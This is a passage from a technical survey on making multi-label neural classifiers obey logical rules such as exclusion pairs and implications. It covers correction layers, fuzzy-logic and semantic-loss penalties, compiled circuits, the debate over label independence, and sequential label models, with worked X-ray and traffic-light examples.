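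None of these measures accounts for how harmful a mistake would be. If missing a fracture is worse than sending a healthy patient for a second examination, a developer could add weight to the findings. Choosing how much to add requires medical judgment, because the amount can't be derived from the logits or the rules.

Greedy selection avoids the NP-hard problem, but its total score can be far below the best one when a label excludes many others. If no label excludes more than d others, the greedy total is at least 1/d of the best total, because each label it keeps blocks at most d labels with equal or lower scores. For example, if a label with a score of 2.0 excludes ten labels that have scores of 1.9 and don't exclude one another, greedy selection keeps only the first label, although the ten together total 19 (author's derivation).

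The convex shortcut is a quadratic program that can be solved in polynomial time for any exclusion graph. It rules out some legal scores, as shown earlier, but projecting onto it never changes the labels of a legal prediction (author's derivation). The projection only lowers scores, so absent labels stay absent. If it lowers a predicted label's score, the new score is the negative of the new score of some label it excludes. Because the prediction was legal, that excluded label was already absent, so its score is negative and the predicted label's score is still positive.

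However, the shortcut can remove too many labels from a forbidden prediction. For three mutually exclusive labels with logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9, the nearest point that meets the condition is (0, 0, 0). Because a score of 0 counts as a yes, the condition needs a small safety margin, which puts all three scores just below 0, so the classifier predicts none of the labels.

### Two easy cases

When every label in a group excludes all the others, three correction methods give the same result. Choosing labels greedily, choosing the most probable allowed set, and making the smallest squared change all keep only the label with the highest score, provided that score is at least 0.

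An implication such as "a dog is an animal" is easy to satisfy. If the score for "animal" is lower than the score for "dog", it is raised to match. In a hierarchy, each label takes the highest score among its own and those of all its subtypes.

The implication is easy to enforce because this method always adds the implied label and never removes the other one. The result is not always the most probable allowed set. With logits of 0.2 for "dog" and −3 for "animal", predicting both gives a total of −2.8, while predicting neither gives 0 (author's example).

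### A constraint layer for hard rules

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extend the idea of raising scores to more complex rules. Their layer accepts rules of the form

A₁ and … and A_k and not A_(k+1) and … and not A_n → A.

For example, if a medical image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, then it shows the lower abdomen. The layer assigns the rule's condition the smallest value among its parts, using 1 − p_B for "not B". It then raises the probability of the conclusion, A, to at least that value.

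The layer must calculate the final value of B before it applies a rule that contains "not B". It can follow this order for every rule if the rule set is stratified, meaning that no chain of rules leads from a label through a negation back to the same label. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that there is then exactly one smallest label set that contains the network's predictions, obeys the rules and includes only additions that the rules support. The layer finds this set in time proportional to the number of rules.

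The rules "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" are not stratified. If the network predicts neither label, adding either one satisfies both rules, and neither result is smaller than the other. In general, such rule sets can have several minimal solutions or none, and finding one, or showing that none exists, can take exponential time. Here the two rules are logically equivalent, since each requires at least one of the labels. A developer can therefore keep only one rule and so decide in advance which label the layer adds (author's observation).

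The layer cannot express exclusion pairs directly. The right side of a rule must be a plain label, so the layer only adds labels, and adding labels cannot repair a violated exclusion. The layer therefore cannot directly express 214 of the 243 ROAD-R rules (author's inference).

If the exclusion graph is bipartite, a developer can get around this by rewriting the exclusions as implications, as described earlier. The X-ray rules allow this in two ways, and the results differ (author's calculation):

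- If the developer replaces the findings, the rules become "no finding implies no effusion" and "no finding implies no fracture". The layer raises "no effusion" and "no fracture" from 0.21 to 0.88, and only "no finding" remains.
- If the developer replaces "no finding" with "abnormal", the rules become "effusion implies abnormal" and "fracture implies abnormal". The layer raises "abnormal" from 0.12 to 0.79, and both findings remain.

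Both versions use the same scores and the same rules. How the developer writes the rules determines, for every image, which labels are kept.

### Self-correcting networks

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) presents a correction layer for classifiers that rank their classes by score. The layer enforces safe-ordering constraints of the form "if P holds for the input, then Q must hold for the order of the scores", where Q can combine comparisons such as y₁ < y₂ with "and" and "or". In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a constraint can require that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

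The layer works in four steps:

1. It checks which conditions P hold for the input and collects the corresponding requirements. If the scores already satisfy them, it changes nothing.
2. It rewrites the requirements as a list of alternatives, each consisting of comparisons that must all hold.
3. It looks for an alternative without contradictions, starting with those that let the top class stay on top. To test one, it draws each comparison as an arrow between two classes. The alternative is possible exactly when the arrows form no cycle.
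4. It puts the classes in an order that agrees with the arrows and distributes the original score values in that order.

For example, suppose the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and a rule forbids the first class from having the lowest score. The layer can return 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. The first class no longer has the lowest score, and the second class still has the highest.

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer's output obeys the rules whenever at least one order of the classes obeys them. If no order does, the layer abstains. They also prove that the layer changes the network's top class only if no allowed order puts that class first. So if the rules always allow the correct class to come first, every correct prediction stays correct.

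For m classes and rules with p₁, p₂, … alternatives, the worst-case cost grows with

p₁ · p₂ · … · log m + m log m,

if one counts a matrix operation as a single step. The size of the network does not appear in this formula. On images, the layer added 0.77 milliseconds to a network with about 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to one with about 24 million. The product of the alternatives can become enormous, since 214 rules with two alternatives each give 2^214 combinations. However, the search stops at the first alternative that works. In tests with random rules, adding rules or alternatives barely affected the time, while adding classes increased it.

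Leino and colleagues also applied the layer to 45 collision avoidance networks, 36 of which broke at least one of their rules. With the layer, all 45 obeyed the rules and had 100% accuracy. A method that trains networks to be safe also made all 45 obey the rules, but with about 94% accuracy. The original networks supplied the test labels, so 100% accuracy means the layer never changed the top advisory on the test inputs, not that the advisories were right.

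A multi-label classifier compares each score with 0, not with the other scores. One can still express an exclusion pair as a safe-ordering constraint by adding an output with a constant score of 0 and counting a label as predicted only if it ranks above this output. The constraint then requires at least one of the two labels to rank below the added output (author's construction). In the X-ray example, "no finding" has the highest score, so the layer keeps it and moves both findings below the added output. The guarantee covers only the top label, so it is less useful when several labels can be correct.

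### Correction layers from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on fast correction layers deals with convex constraints. *Pinet* (2025) adds a layer that projects the network's output onto a closed convex set, which may depend on the input. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents ProjNet, which handles linear constraints and runs its projection on a graphics processor. Projection moves a forbidden output only as far as the boundary of the allowed set, so ProjNet adds steps that let outputs reach the interior.

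Neither layer can represent the L-shaped region of an exclusion pair. Both could enforce the convex shortcut because it consists of linear inequalities, but doing so would tend to remove too many labels (author's inference).

*ENFORCE* (2025) offers a projection layer for nonlinear constraints, which can include an exclusion between two labels, written as min(z_u, z_v) < 0. But a method that moves step by step from the raw scores tends to find a nearby solution and does not compare all combinations of labels (author's inference).

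*DisjunctiveNet* handles either/or rules directly. Suppose an output must lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, and the network returns 4.5. The convex hull of the allowed values runs from 0 to 10, so projecting onto it would leave 4.5 unchanged. The method therefore first pairs each allowed value with its distance from 4.5. The smallest distance is 1.5 in the lower interval, at 3, and 2.5 in the upper one, at 7. The convex hull of these pairs contains no point with a distance below 1.5, so a linear program that minimises the distance returns 3. The output is guaranteed to satisfy the rule only if the solver returns a corner of the hull, as the simplex method does.

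With several rules, the exact version has to combine one alternative from each rule, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. A faster version forms a convex hull for each rule separately, but its output can break the rules. For example, if three mutually exclusive labels each have a logit of 1, the faster version lowers each logit to 0.5, a total change of 1.5, and the classifier still predicts all three. Satisfying the rules requires removing two labels, a total change of 2 (author's calculation). The faster version gives the right answer for the X-ray rules, as it does for every bipartite exclusion graph.

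On a synthetic cooling-control task with up to seven rules, the exact version took 29 milliseconds per input and the faster one took 25, compared with less than a microsecond for the network alone. Both are much slower than Leino and colleagues' layer, but they also handle rules about numerical values.

*DisjunctiveNet* also discusses the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which Stoian and Giunchiglia published in 2025. The layer moves each output in turn to its nearest permitted value, following a fixed order. In the X-ray example, "no finding" would stay if it came first in the order, and both findings would stay if "no finding" came last (author's inference).

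| Layer | Accepted constraints | Convex only? | Exclusion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pinet* | Closed convex sets | Yes | Only through the convex shortcut |
| ProjNet | Linear constraints | Yes | Only through the convex shortcut |
| *ENFORCE* | Nonlinear constraints | No | Possible to write down, but not its purpose |
| Disjunctive Refinement Layer | Linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" | No | Yes, with a result that depends on the order |
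| *DisjunctiveNet* | Linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" | No | Yes, but the exact version can grow exponentially |

### The cost at inference

Francobaldi and Lombardi object that exact correction for exclusion pairs is NP-hard and has to run for every input. On their hardest rules, they measured a slowdown of up to 2^13 times compared with an uncorrected model.

Typical predictions may be easier to correct than the worst case. A legal prediction needs no correction, and correcting a forbidden one involves only the labels it predicts. Groups of labels with no exclusions between them can also be corrected separately, as in the earlier example of the four triangles.

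A system with a deadline can start with the greedy answer and search for a better one until time runs out. Every answer it finds obeys the exclusions, so stopping early can give a worse answer but not one that breaks them (author's suggestion). This fails if other rules require certain labels, because finding even one allowed set can then be hard.

### Legal but wrong answers

Correction guarantees that a prediction is allowed, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the patient has an effusion and a fracture, greedy choice drops both true labels and keeps the false one, so a prediction with one wrong label becomes one with three.

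Correction cannot reduce the share of inputs whose labels are all predicted correctly, provided that the true label sets obey the rules and the method changes only predictions that break them. Under these conditions, every prediction it changes already had at least one wrong label (author's derivation). Correction can still lower per-label accuracy.

A forbidden raw prediction also shows that at least one label is wrong, and correcting it silently hides that warning. A hospital could send all such images to a radiologist, or only those where the best two repairs have similar probabilities, as in the X-ray example, where the odds between them are only 1.8 to 1. This reduces automation but avoids guessing (author's suggestion).

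### Training with or without the correction

A third objection is that a network learns nothing from a rule applied only after training. *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda, 2022) examines when this matters. A concurrent verifier checks each output as the model runs and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Unlike the verifiers discussed earlier, it doesn't prove anything about all inputs.

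They show that if the available models include a perfect one and training finds a model with an error of at most ε, correcting that model only at inference gives an error at most ε above the lowest that any corrected model can achieve. The trained model differs from the perfect one on at most a share ε of inputs, so after correction the two still differ on at most that share. No corrected model can beat the corrected perfect model, which is wrong only where the rules forbid the true answer.

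If no available model is perfect, this guarantee can fail even when the rules are always true. Suppose that model A is wrong on 10% of inputs and its errors all satisfy the rules, while model B is wrong on 12% and its errors all break a rule that only the right answer satisfies on those inputs. Training without the rule selects A because it has the lower error, but correction cannot improve A. If the correction is in place during training, B is selected instead, because correction reduces its error to zero (author's example).

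Nishino and colleagues also analyse training with the correction in place. Some standard upper bounds on a model's error add its training error to a term for how flexible the available models are. The correction never increases the flexibility term, but it can increase the training error, because a corrected model misclassifies every example whose label the rules forbid.

Their procedure checks at most K answers per input for a classifier with K classes. If every label set counts as a class, K doubles with each additional label. They note that additional constraints can turn an easy optimisation problem into an intractable one when outputs have several parts.

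Experiments with training through a correction layer have had mixed results. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz found that the usual loss can push the network towards a wrong label. Suppose an image shows an animal that is not a dog, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and "animal" 0.1. The layer raises "animal" to 0.3, so increasing "dog" lowers the loss even though that label is wrong. They changed the loss so that "dog" can raise "animal" only when the image shows a dog. On 16 datasets, their models trained with this loss outperformed standard multi-label methods with correction added afterwards.

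Leino and colleagues found no clear advantage in simply training with their layer in place. In *DisjunctiveNet*, training with the projection improved cell-type classification when labelled data were scarce. With more data, the unconstrained network had the highest F1 score, although it broke the rules far more often.

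## Training with penalties and with restricted output distributions

A correction layer repairs scores that a network has already produced, but developers can also use the rules to shape the scores themselves. They can add a penalty for broken rules to the training objective, or replace the separate label probabilities with a distribution over whole label sets that gives forbidden sets zero probability.

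### Turning "not both" into a number

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that follow the slope of a loss function. The yes-or-no indicator in an exclusion rule is flat everywhere except at its jump, so it gives training no direction. A penalty replaces it with a function that changes gradually with the probabilities. The objective becomes

data loss + λ · penalty,

where the data loss measures disagreement with the true labels and λ is a positive weight that the developer chooses.

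Many penalties come from fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A function called a t-norm computes the degree of truth of "u and v" from the degrees of u and v. That result is the penalty for violating "not both u and v". The table shows the penalties under three common t-norms for the X-ray example, where the probabilities are 0.88 for "no finding" and 0.79 for each finding (author's calculation).

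| Form | Penalty for one pair | Value for each pair | Total for both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p_u · p_v | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Minimum | min(p_u, p_v) | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, p_u + p_v − 1) | 0.67 | 1.33 |

All three agree with ordinary "and" when each probability is 0 or 1. They differ most in uncertain cases. If both probabilities are 0.5, the penalties are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.

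### Which label gives way

The slope of the product penalty with respect to p_u is the sum of the probabilities of u's forbidden partners. The slope of the Łukasiewicz penalty is the number of those partners v for which p_u + p_v exceeds 1. In the example, the slope for "no finding" is 1.57 under the product penalty and 2 under the Łukasiewicz penalty. For each finding, the slopes are 0.88 and 1.

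The penalty's slope with respect to a logit is its slope with respect to the probability times p(1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid. If all labels have the same probability, the downward push on a label's logit is proportional to its number of forbidden partners. Suppose one label excludes 11 others and all 12 have a probability of 0.5. The product penalty then has a slope of 1.375 for the central label and 0.125 for each of the others (author's derivation). A label that excludes many others, such as "no finding", is therefore at particular risk of losing recall.

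The slope of the minimum penalty, by contrast, affects only the less probable label in each pair. In the X-ray example, the penalty pushes down the probabilities of both findings but not that of "no finding".

Even the strongest push doesn't determine which labels stay in the prediction, because the labels' logits start at different distances from 0. The table shows the result of lowering the penalty in tiny steps until the prediction obeys both rules, changing the three logits directly and ignoring the data loss (author's calculation).

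| Penalty | Initial slope for "no finding" | Initial slope for each finding | First allowed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.165 | 0.148 | "No finding", with a logit of 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.168 | "No finding", with a logit of 2.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.210 | 0.168 | Both findings, with logits of 0.09 |

The product and Łukasiewicz results hold only by small margins. If one keeps minimizing the product penalty, the score for "no finding" also drops below 0 and the classifier predicts nothing, because the penalty keeps falling as the probabilities shrink. In real training, the data loss counteracts this, and each step changes weights that all images share.

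### What a small penalty guarantees

Of the three penalties, only Łukasiewicz can reach zero with finite scores. It is zero when p_u + p_v ≤ 1, which is the convex shortcut plus the case of equality. If both logits are exactly 0, equality holds and the classifier predicts both labels despite the zero penalty. Replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.99 prevents this (author's derivation).

The product and minimum penalties can only approach zero, but their averages put an upper limit on the violation rate. When a classifier predicts two exclusive labels, both probabilities are at least 0.5, so the product is at least 0.25 and the minimum is at least 0.5. The violation rate on a set of inputs is therefore at most four times the total product penalty averaged over those inputs, or twice the total minimum penalty averaged the same way. The Łukasiewicz penalty gives no such limit, because two probabilities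 of 0.501 break the rule but incur a penalty of only 0.002 (author's derivation).

None of this extends to new inputs. Suppose the input is a number x between −1 and 1, the training data contain only x = −1 and x = 1, and

z_u = 0.5 + 0.5·max(x, 0) − 1.5·max(−x, 0),

with z_v the mirror image. At x = 1 the logits are 1 and −1, and at x = −1 they are −1 and 1, so the Łukasiewicz penalty is zero on all training data. But at x = 0 both logits are 0.5, and the network predicts both labels for every x between −1/3 and 1/3 (author's construction). Raising λ would change nothing, because there is no penalty left to multiply. This is why penalties are often called soft constraints. On ROAD-R, none of the three that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested significantly reduced the number of predictions with violations.

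In an early attempt to train with hard constraints, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, 2017) trained a network to locate 17 body joints in photographs, with six symmetry rules such as equal lengths for the left and right forearms. Their method chose each constraint's weight automatically, but it was 10 to 100 times slower than penalties and no more accurate. It also did not fully satisfy the rules on the training data, because each step could handle only some of the constraints and could undo earlier progress on the rest.

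### Semantic loss

Pairwise penalties add up the rules one by one, so redundant rules like those in ROAD-R put extra pressure on labels that other rules already restrict. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced a penalty that avoids this by considering all the rules together. The semantic loss is

−log(total probability of all allowed label sets).

It depends only on which label sets are allowed, so two ways of writing the same rules always give the same value.

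In the X-ray example, this total is about 0.16, as calculated earlier, so the loss is −ln 0.16 ≈ 1.84. Applying the formula to each pair separately and adding the results would give a higher loss of 2.36, because the two rules often fail together (author's calculation).

For independent label probabilities, the slope of the semantic loss with respect to the logit of label k is

p_k − P(k | the rules hold).

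The second term is the probability of label k after one discards all forbidden sets and rescales the rest. The slope is 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63 for "no finding" and 0.79 − 0.59 = 0.20 for each finding. If one again changes only the logits in tiny steps, the logit of "no finding" reaches 0 while both findings still have logits of about 0.9, a much wider margin than with the Łukasiewicz penalty. The effect of many partners is also stronger. When one label excludes 11 others and all 12 have a probability of 0.5, the slope is almost 0.5 for that label and about 0.0002 for each of the others (author's derivation).

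The 2017 work used the rule "exactly one class applies" to learn from unlabelled images. The semantic loss is 0.81 when three classes each have probability one third, and about 0.04 when their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 (author's calculation). Minimizing it therefore pushes the network to put most of the probability on one class, even for an image with no label. Training on these images together with some labelled ones gave results at or near the best of the time on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

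Exclusion pairs provide a weaker signal, because a network can make the semantic loss almost zero by giving every label a very low probability. A small semantic loss still limits the violation rate. As shown earlier, whenever a classifier predicts a forbidden pair, the allowed sets have a total probability of at most 0.75, so the loss is at least 0.288. The violation rate is therefore at most about 3.5 times the average loss, but this bound applies only to the inputs included in the average (author's derivation).

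### Compiling the rules into a circuit

The sum over allowed sets is #P-hard to calculate in general, as shown earlier, and training would need it for every example at every step. A common solution is to translate the rules once into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. For the X-ray rules, the circuit is the earlier formula for the probability that the rules hold:

(1 − p_no finding) + p_no finding · (1 − p_effusion) · (1 − p_fracture).

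The result is correct because the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. Decomposable means that it multiplies only terms about different labels, so their probabilities can be multiplied if the labels are independent. Deterministic means that the alternatives it adds can never both be true, so it counts no label set twice. The two alternatives here meet this condition because "no finding" is absent in the first and present in the second.

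Evaluating a circuit visits each operation once, so it takes time linear in the circuit's size. A second pass, run backward, computes the gradients used in training. A circuit can be far smaller than the list of allowed sets. For example, the four separate triangles described earlier have 256 allowed sets, but their total probability is a product of four factors, each a sum of four terms (author's derivation).

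Once each alternative includes every label explicitly, replacing each sum with a maximum gives the most probable allowed set of labels. In the X-ray example, the first alternative becomes 0.119 · 0.79 · 0.79 = 0.074 and the second is 0.040, so the most probable allowed set contains both findings. The same circuit can therefore be used for both training and correction.

The difficulty remains because the circuit may be exponentially large. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, compiled ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the types of things in a domain and the relations between them. An ontology about music might state that nothing is both an artist and a record label, and that only artists can influence artists. The first statement is an exclusion pair, and the second consists of implications.

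Lazzari and colleagues generated random ontologies with 5 to 100 types and 5 to 50 relations. The average number of clauses grew exponentially with the size of the ontology. They then tried to compile the ontologies with at most 25 types and 25 relations, and some did not finish compiling within the ten-minute limit. They name this as the main limitation of their approach, though they used only one compiler and others might do better.

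Once a circuit exists, using it takes little computation. In a test with 10 types and 5 relations, a circuit running on a graphics processor checked large sets of facts for contradictions almost a thousand times faster than two standard reasoning programs. Those programs support richer languages, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of doing the difficult computation in advance.

### "One of these two, unsure which"

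Semantic loss usually treats the labels as independent given the input, which limits the kinds of uncertainty a network can express. If a blurry image shows a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green, the correct distribution gives 50% to "red only", 50% to "green only" and nothing to "both" or "neither". A network with independent labels can set both probabilities to 0.5, but it then gives 25% to each of the four combinations. In general, "both" has probability p_red · p_green, which is zero only if the network assigns zero probability to red or to green.

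*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to criticise the independence assumption. The calibrated answer of 0.5 for each light has a semantic loss of −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29, so training pushes the network away from it and towards ruling out one of the lights without evidence. The Łukasiewicz penalty does not have this effect on a single pair, because it is zero when the probabilities add up to 1 (author's observation).

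They prove more generally that an independent distribution has zero semantic loss exactly when the labels it is certain about guarantee that the rules hold, whatever the other labels are. For exclusion pairs, this means that the labels with positive probability form an independent set in the exclusion graph. The solutions therefore consist of one piece for each maximal independent set, the same number as there are convex pieces of score space, which is 81 for the four triangles (author's derivation).

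Their theorem on convexity also matches the earlier result about scores. The semantic loss, as a function of independent label probabilities, is convex only if the rules fix certain labels and leave the others free. The solutions can also be disconnected. For "exactly one", each solution is an isolated point, so any path between two solutions passes through points with a higher loss. Exclusion pairs avoid this problem because all the pieces of their solution set meet at the point where every label has probability zero (author's derivation).

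Van Krieken and colleagues then minimised the semantic loss for the traffic light from many starting points, each with a probability of 0.7 for "both". With two independent probabilities, every run ended with one light certainly off. With a softmax over all four combinations, the results varied more, but most were still near certainty. A more flexible distribution can represent the right uncertainty, but minimising the semantic loss alone does not produce it.

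One possible defence is to keep the independent probabilities but condition on the rules, by discarding "both" and rescaling the rest. If each light has a probability of 0.99, this gives about 49.7% to each light alone and 0.5% to neither, which is close to the right answer. But before conditioning, the network gives 98% to "both" and has a semantic loss of 3.9 (author's calculation). Training with the semantic loss would push the network away from these probabilities, so Van Krieken and colleagues reject this defence for networks trained that way.

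Training can also aim for certainty. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) describes an extension that favors the lowest entropy, or least uncertainty, among distributions that satisfy the rules. This suits tasks where each input has one clear answer, but on the blurry traffic light it would reward an arbitrary choice. Van Krieken and colleagues tested a term that rewards uncertainty instead and found that it counteracts the bias.

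### The dispute over independence

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the bias to missing negative examples. The semantic loss in the 2024 analysis uses only examples that obey the rule. They add examples that break it, with a loss of −log(1 − P), where P is the probability that the rule holds.

The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, where a one stands for a light that is on and a zero for a light that is off. The networks learned only whether each pair obeyed "at most one light is on", not which lights were on. The dataset had 3,200 training examples and 200 test examples.

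- With positive and negative examples, two independent networks learned to recognise each light almost perfectly.
- With positive examples only, the same design predicted that both lights were off for every input, including those with both lights on.
- A single softmax over the four combinations, trained with positive and negative examples, tended to give all legal inputs the same answer. Whichever legal combination started with a higher probability gained further ground.

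The last result shows that dropping the independence assumption can make learning worse when supervision is weak. Each of the two separate networks received only its own light as input, which was a useful restriction.

However, the proposed remedy needs negative examples, which are rarely available for the classifiers discussed here. If a rule is always true, no image breaks it. For example, no X-ray shows a healthy patient with an effusion. Ordinary labels can prevent the trivial solution instead, and, as Faronius and Dos Martires point out, developers often use semantic loss alongside a data loss. The digits in their experiment were also clear enough to identify, so it did not test whether a network can express real uncertainty between two labels (author's assessment).

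On that narrower question, they concede that systems with a fixed, finite vocabulary cannot represent every distribution with independent choices. Richer languages can avoid this limit by adding hidden choices. For the traffic light, one independent choice can decide whether any light is on, and another can decide which light it is. If the first probability is 1 and the second is 0.5, exactly one light is on and each is equally likely. Both can never be on together, because the second choice selects only one light (author's example).

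In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied with a formal proof that independent labels can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations. They argue that such models therefore cannot recognise reasoning shortcuts, where a system gets the final answer right for the wrong reasons. The limit on representation seems settled for models that treat the labels themselves as independent, but how much it harms training depends on what other supervision the network receives.

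For exclusion pairs, the limit matters less when users need only yes-or-no labels than when a doctor or a program uses the probability of each combination. The true probabilities of two exclusive labels add up to at most 1, so predicting every label with a probability of at least one half gives at most one of the two, unless both probabilities are exactly one half.

### Distributions that exclude forbidden sets

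A network can avoid the problem by assigning probabilities directly to allowed label sets. The simplest way is to condition on the rules during training as well as at inference. In the X-ray example, the probability of each allowed set is e raised to the sum of its logits, divided by the total of these values over all allowed sets (author's calculation).

| Allowed set | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
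| Empty | 1.0 | 3.4% |
| No finding | 7.4 | 25.3% |
| Effusion | 3.7 | 12.6% |
| Fracture | 3.7 | 12.6% |
| Effusion and fracture | 13.5 | 46.1% |

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the true set's probability. This equals the usual data loss for independent labels minus the semantic loss (author's derivation). Because the semantic loss is subtracted, training no longer discourages the raw network from assigning probability to forbidden sets. A developer who later removes the rule layer may therefore find many more violations than in a network trained without rules.

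*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more flexible version, in which the network's output sets the weights of the alternatives inside a compiled circuit. For the traffic light, the circuit can have the alternatives "red only", "green only" and "neither", and the network can weight them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. No weights can give "both" a positive probability, because the circuit has no alternative for it. Ahmed and colleagues report perfect compliance and higher accuracy than competing methods on tasks that include hierarchical labels, finding paths and learning preferences.

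The guarantee covers every input, including ones unlike the training data, but only if the final prediction is a set of labels that has nonzero probability under the distribution. Choosing the most probable set or sampling one from the distribution meets this condition. Predicting every label whose individual probability exceeds one half can violate it. For example, if the rule is "exactly one of three labels" and the labels have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, this method predicts none of them (author's example).

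*Casper* (2026) presents a projection-based layer and defines success as obeying the rules even when one picks the most probable value of each output separately. The layer is meant to work with any network, scale to large problems and need no engineering beyond the list of rules.

Lazzari and colleagues compared semantic loss with a semantic probabilistic layer on synthetic data. Their ontology had 10 mutually exclusive types and 5 relations, with rules about which types can have which relations. For each example, the network had to identify the types of two individuals and the relations between them, which makes 25 labels and 90 exclusion pairs (author's arithmetic). They made the inputs by adding random noise to the true labels, using four kinds of noise. They trained on 1,000 examples, tested on 500 and averaged three runs.

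The table gives the share of predictions that obeyed the rules and the share that matched all 25 labels. The semantic loss had a weight of 0.01.

| Noise | Plain network: obeyed | Matched | Semantic loss: obeyed | Matched | Probabilistic layer: obeyed | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all inputs | 29.1% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 13.2% | 100% | 21.9% |
| Different for each input | 30.7% | 30.6% | 98.5% | 30.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
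| Wishart | 0.7% | 6.1% | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 25.6% |
| Inverse Wishart | 13.3% | 16.4% | 99.8% | 14.8% | 100% | 29.1% |

Some of the figures for the plain network cannot be right as described. The true labels come from the circuit, so a prediction that matches all of them must also obey the rules. Yet in the last two rows, more predictions match the labels than obey the rules. The large gain from semantic loss is also surprising, because about 98% or more of the predictions still obeyed the rules when its weight was reduced a hundredfold (author's observation).

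A second experiment, in which the types of both individuals were known and the network predicted only the relations, supports a more cautious view. The plain network's predictions satisfied the rules in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the noise. Semantic loss barely changed this (68% to 89%), while the probabilistic layer reached 100% each time. The layer also matched all labels more often than the plain network on three of the four datasets, and slightly less often on the fourth (46.2% against 46.9%).

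The layer's design guarantees full compliance, but the evidence for its gains in accuracy comes from these measurements. Lazzari and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

### Predicting one label at a time

Circuits can become too large when there are many labels. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of joint distribution. A base model first gives each label a separate probability. A second network then goes through the labels in a fixed order and computes the probability of each one given the base model's probabilities and the values already chosen for earlier labels. The probability of a complete label set is the product of these conditional probabilities.

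This design can express that exactly one of two labels is present when it is uncertain which one. The second network can give the first label a probability of 0.5, then give the second label a probability of 0 if the first is present and 1 if it is absent (author's example).

Calculating the probability of one complete set of labels is easy, but finding the most probable set is intractable in general. A greedy search, which takes the more likely answer for each label in turn, can miss the most probable set. Suppose one set contains the first label and has a probability of 0.4, while three sets without that label have 0.2 each. The first label is absent with a probability of 0.6, so a greedy search rejects it and ends with a set with a probability of 0.2 (author's example).

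Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k most probable partial answers. At each step, it extends each of them with "yes" and "no" and keeps the best k. With k = 4 and 174 labels, this takes at most 696 runs of the second network, compared with 2^174 possible label sets (author's arithmetic). In the experiments, k = 1 was clearly worse than larger values, and accuracy levelled off at around k = 4. On three datasets small enough for an exact search, the top answer from a beam of 10 was correct as often as the top answer from the exact search.

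The basic version learns from labelled data without using the rules and does not guarantee that its answers obey them. In the enforcement variant, a satisfiability solver checks each partial answer and removes any that cannot be extended to an allowed set. The search therefore never gets stuck, and its final answer always obeys the rules (author's inference). The beam search may miss the most probable allowed set, but this affects only accuracy, not whether the answer obeys the rules.

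If the only rules are exclusion pairs, the check is trivial, because answering "no" for every remaining label completes any partial answer without adding a conflict. Other rules can make each check NP-hard, although modern solvers handle many large cases.

Buleshnyi and colleagues tested their model on 11 datasets with 6 to 174 labels and 1 to 344 rules, comparing it with the base model alone and with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's constraint layer. The table shows six of the datasets. Accuracy is the share of examples with every label correct.

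| Dataset | Base accuracy | Constraint layer accuracy | Sequential accuracy | Base violation rate | Sequential violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 26.4% | 31.1% | 34.9% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Yeast | 18.5% | 17.6% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Arts | 20.9% | 22.2% | 36.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Enron | 12.2% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Genbase | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| CAL500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |

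The sequential model was more accurate than both alternatives on eight of the nine datasets left after excluding Genbase, where all models were nearly perfect, and CAL500, where no model got a single example fully right. The gain does not seem to come from size alone, since a deeper base model did not close the gap on the three datasets where it was tested.

On the four datasets where the base model broke rules in over 10% of cases, the sequential model rarely or never broke them, so enforcing the rules barely changed its accuracy. But training does not guarantee compliance. On CAL500, a music dataset with 174 labels, the sequential model broke rules that the base model had satisfied.

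They also tried to learn from unlabelled examples by lowering the probability of forbidden sets found by beam search. The results were erratic. With half of the training data unlabelled, accuracy on the Medical dataset rose by 5.4 points, but with 90% unlabelled, accuracy on Genbase fell by 70.5 points. The penalty may have outweighed the data loss, because it sums the logarithms of the forbidden sets' probabilities, which can fall without limit (author's inference). Training on the model's own best allowed predictions was more stable but rarely helped much.

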